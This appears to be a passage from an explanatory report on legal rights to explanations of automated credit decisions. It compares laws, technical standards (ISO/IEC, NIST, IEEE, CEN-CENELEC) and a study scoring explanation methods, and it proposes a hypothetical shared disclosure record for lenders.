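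| EU: AI Act, Article 86 (start date disputed) | Company using the system | Request after a decision based on a high-risk system, if no other EU law gives the right | System's role and main elements of the decision | National authorities |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refusal of credit, by any method | Specific principal reasons | Federal regulators, courts |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Company using the system | Refusal that an automated system materially influenced | Decision and system's role; data details on request | Attorney general |
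| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developer or business using the system | Operating high-impact AI | Results, main criteria and overview of training data, where feasible | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| South Korea: Credit Information Act | Credit agency or lender | Request about an automated credit assessment | Result, main criteria and outline of the information used | Financial Services Commission |
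| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Organisation controlling the data | Request after an automated decision with a major effect | Not specified | Cyberspace Administration and other departments, courts |

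## What can technical standards make uniform?

Laws give loan applicants a right to an explanation from the lender but don't specify how to produce or test it. Technical standards could specify both. A standard is a document in which experts from companies, universities and public bodies agree on terms, procedures or tests. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or contract can make them compulsory.

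### Four things a standard could fix

A standard could specify the vocabulary of explanations, their contents, the method and settings used to produce them, or the test they must pass. Each would have a different effect on developers A and B, whose models give the same applicant the same score even though A's uses only income and B's uses only savings.

A shared vocabulary would be the easiest standard to adopt, because lenders would have to relabel some data but not change their models. Lenders using the two models would agree on what "main reason" means and on whether "income" means pay before or after tax. Without that agreement, two letters that both mention income could refer to different figures. A letter could still give a false reason while using every term correctly.

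A standard for the letters' contents could require each one to give the reasons in order of weight, the applicant's figure for each reason, the comparison group and a counterfactual. The applicant could then compare the two letters and see that more savings would help only with B's model. The letters would be longer and would reveal more about how each model works. A form with space for only one main reason would also force a choice when two reasons have almost equal weight.

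A standard that specified the method would remove differences that come from the choice of calculation, but much would depend on the settings. For example, observational SHAP values would make the two letters match, but only by giving weight to inputs that the models don't use. The standard would also need regular updates as methods improved, and a method that suits a random forest may not suit a language model.

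A common test would let each lender choose its own method. A regulator could score how well readers of the letters predict the lender's other decisions, for example by normalized simulatability gain. Readers of A's letter should expect extra income to help and extra savings to make no difference, so the test would penalise the matching observational letters. The lenders would have to pay for readers and extra runs of their models. The standard would have to specify the readers and the cases, because both affect the score. Developers could also tune their letters to a test they knew in advance.

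### International and American documents

The international document closest to this subject is TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, published in September 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It deals mainly with vocabulary and the choice of method. It classifies explanations by properties such as depth, completeness and the expertise of the audience. It also covers each stage of a system's life, including an evaluation of the explanation component before the system goes into use. An appendix covers risks such as confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

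TS 6254 is guidance. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or its members are not ready to agree on a full international standard. This one gives a "non-exhaustive" list of methods and lets the organisation choose, so a lender could follow it closely and still choose a method that gives applicants the wrong reasons. Danish Standards (2025), which publishes the same text in Denmark, gives it only the status of information.

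A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines a "rationale" as identifying causes that affected the system's decision. A "justification" gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used them. An "explanation" can express either one. If A's letter gave low savings as the reason for a refusal, it could therefore count as an explanation even though A's model ignores savings, because low savings might justify one. A law using these definitions would require faithfulness if it required a rationale, but not if it required only an explanation.

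The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. This is close to what the prediction test measures. But the definition sets no minimum score, and an explanation could predict decisions well while naming the wrong feature.

In the United States, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out principles for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute:

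- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

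A false but readable letter would meet the first two principles and fail the third. The knowledge-limits principle covers a problem that better letters cannot solve. A letter might faithfully and clearly explain why a model trained on German loans from the 1970s refused a present-day applicant, but the model should not have been used to assess that applicant.

The NIST principles are not binding either. Phillips and colleagues present them as a guide for future research, and wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy. The principles therefore give a regulator useful categories for requirements, but no threshold for deciding whether an explanation meets them.

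IEEE, an international engineering association, has come closer to a standard that an assessor can check. Its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate requirements for groups such as users and accident investigators. In 2024, IEEE also published IEEE 2894, a guide to designing explainable AI systems. IEEE guides suggest approaches without requiring them. Transparency levels would make lenders easier to compare, but the information from a lender that offers more of it is not necessarily more faithful.

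### European standards for the AI Act

Standards that support the EU's AI Act can have more legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission can list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Listing gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can still show compliance in another way.

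CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standards, are behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported in July that the first standard, on quality management, had appeared. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy database, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how AI providers organise their work, so a company could document every step and still produce unfaithful explanations.

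The standards closest to explanations are at earlier stages. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft on human oversight, has clauses on helping designated people interpret outputs and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. According to DIN, public comment closed on 7 October 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that a part on logging reached the same stage in May. Good logs would help an auditor rerun a refusal with the original inputs and model. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists another part on transparency, which is to contain requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that market AI systems or put them into service.

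Even the finished set of standards may not settle what a refused applicant receives. The oversight draft covers people who supervise a system, such as loan officers, and the quality standard covers companies that provide systems, but the lender using the system has to write to the applicant. A presumption of conformity with the AI Act also would not show that the letter complies with the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

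The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make standards development more open. Access to the published standards is another problem. ISO/IEC charge 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254, so an applicant who wanted to know what guidance a lender had followed would have to buy it.

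### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Without a finished standard, a lender might look for a ranking of explanation methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026) uses expert judgements to rank ten methods against several parts of the Act, including Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision.

The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The first scores came from ChatGPT, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

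For Article 86, the score is the average of three parts: faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Robustness has two components, stability (weight 1) and resistance to manipulation (weight 0.5). Anchors, which explains a decision with a short rule, has marks of 1 and 3 for these. Dividing the marks by 5 gives 0.2 and 0.6, so its robustness is

(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33

The same calculation gives these scores for five of the methods:

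| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the Act's rules on instructions and human oversight (0.84) and on technical documentation (0.76). The rankings stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the experts' marks.

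Modest changes to those marks would alter the result. If SHAP's stability mark fell from 4 to 2 and both its faithfulness marks fell from 5 to 4, its Article 86 score would fall to 0.64, below Anchors, RuleSHAP and DiCE. Lower marks would be defensible because the study's top marks for faithfulness depend on SHAP values being exact, and Hwang and colleagues found that estimated values can vary substantially between runs. Observational SHAP values would also not deserve SHAP's full marks for "no false positives".

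The researchers say that a high score does not prove compliance. The scores are more useful as a structured checklist than as a reason to make SHAP compulsory. They also assess only the calculation, so a narrator could still write a false letter from a high-scoring method's numbers.

### A shared set of concepts

A standard vocabulary normally applies to the people who write explanations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose building it into the model. Their team at the AI company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model that expresses part of its computation in terms of a fixed set of concepts.

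They first built the set with a system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model tagged each passage with topics, purposes and tones. Atlas grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. Another model then learned to label text with these concepts, and its labels became part of Steerling-8B's training data.

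Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before its output. For each possible next word, the layer divides the word's score into a contribution from each concept and a remainder:

score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

Suppose the score for "refuse" is 2.3, made up of 1.2 from debt, 0.7 from low income and a remainder of 0.4. If someone switched off the debt concept in this layer, the score would fall by exactly 1.2, to 1.1. The model adds up these contributions to produce its answer, so no separate method has to estimate them. Training also regularly hides words from the model, so researchers can remove part of an input without giving it something unfamiliar.

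Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers also trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power. The loss in performance did not grow with scale, and larger models passed more of their predictions through the concepts. This is good evidence that developers can build such a layer without a severe loss in performance, although Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

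The explanations still have gaps. Some of the score can come from the unnamed remainder. A concept can also carry information that its name does not reveal, such as Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If a lender's "low income" concept did the same, a letter could list its contribution correctly without revealing sex discrimination. The labels are also approximate, since the researchers counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance to the passage. And an applicant cannot tell from a topic such as debt how much debt would be acceptable.

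Under the proposal, the set stays the same across training runs, so explanations of answers from different runs' models can use the same terms and be compared. The reasons may still differ, because one model might give most weight to debt and another to income.

Separate developers could in principle share the set of concepts, because the names and descriptions exist before anyone trains a model. They would also need to share the model that labels the text, or "debt" might include mortgages for one developer but not for another. Each would have to build the concept layer into its own model, preferably from the start, since Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when a developer adds it later. A lender using a commercial model would depend on that model's developer to build in the layer.

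### Uniform rules or rules for each reader?

Uniform rules would help applicants compare lenders, and auditors could run the same tests on every lender instead of learning a new system each time. Fixing the rules in advance would also make selective reporting harder, because a lender could no longer pick its rule for counterfactuals after seeing the results, as in the example from Hinns and colleagues. But a common rule could still favour a counterfactual that leaves out gender, so a standard would need to separately require lenders to report any direct effect of a protected characteristic.

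The argument for letting explanations vary is that different readers need different things. Applicants want to know what to correct or change, loan officers need to spot bad recommendations, and auditors need the full figures. Phillips and colleagues write that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist". The experiments with readers support this view, because explanations helped people with logic questions but not with predictions of income. In Germany, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026) already takes this approach by setting out transparency requirements according to how people use a system.

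A standard can accommodate both arguments if it fixes the facts behind an explanation but lets the presentation vary. The applicant's letter could be short, the loan officer's screen could show evidence on both sides, and the auditor's file could contain every SHAP value. All three should come from the same calculation, because the reasons for a refusal do not depend on who is reading. The letter also need not be tailored to each applicant. The AI Act scoring study notes that the law often lets an explanation address a typical reader, such as the average customer.

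Under this approach, a common method is the least important of the four things to standardize. Lenders could use different methods as long as they disclosed the settings and passed the same test.

### A record that two lenders could both complete

The record below illustrates a hypothetical form, with invented test results and dates. It uses the models of developers A and B and assumes that both lenders approve applicants who score −1 or higher.

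| Item | Lender using A's model | Lender using B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Refused, score −3 | Refused, score −3 |
| Main reason, with SHAP value | Income of €22,000 (−3) | Savings of €5,000 (−3) |
| Inputs with no effect | Savings | Income |
| Smallest change that would lead to approval | Income of €32,000 | Savings of €15,000 |
| Did the lender rerun the model to confirm this? | Yes | Yes |
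| Direct effect of protected characteristics | None | None |
| Method and comparison | Exact interventional SHAP, average applicant | Exact interventional SHAP, average applicant |
| Date the lender fixed these settings | 1 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| Same main reason in repeated runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Decisions that test readers predicted correctly, without and with the letters | 62%, then 87% | 64%, then 85% |
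| Source of the wording | Narrator, with figures checked by software | Narrator, with figures checked by software |

The applicant could receive the first four rows in a letter, and an auditor could receive the whole record. The two lenders use the same method and comparison group, so the difference in their reasons comes from their models.

A lender could falsify the record, so an auditor would still need access to the model, but the record would give the auditor specific claims to check.
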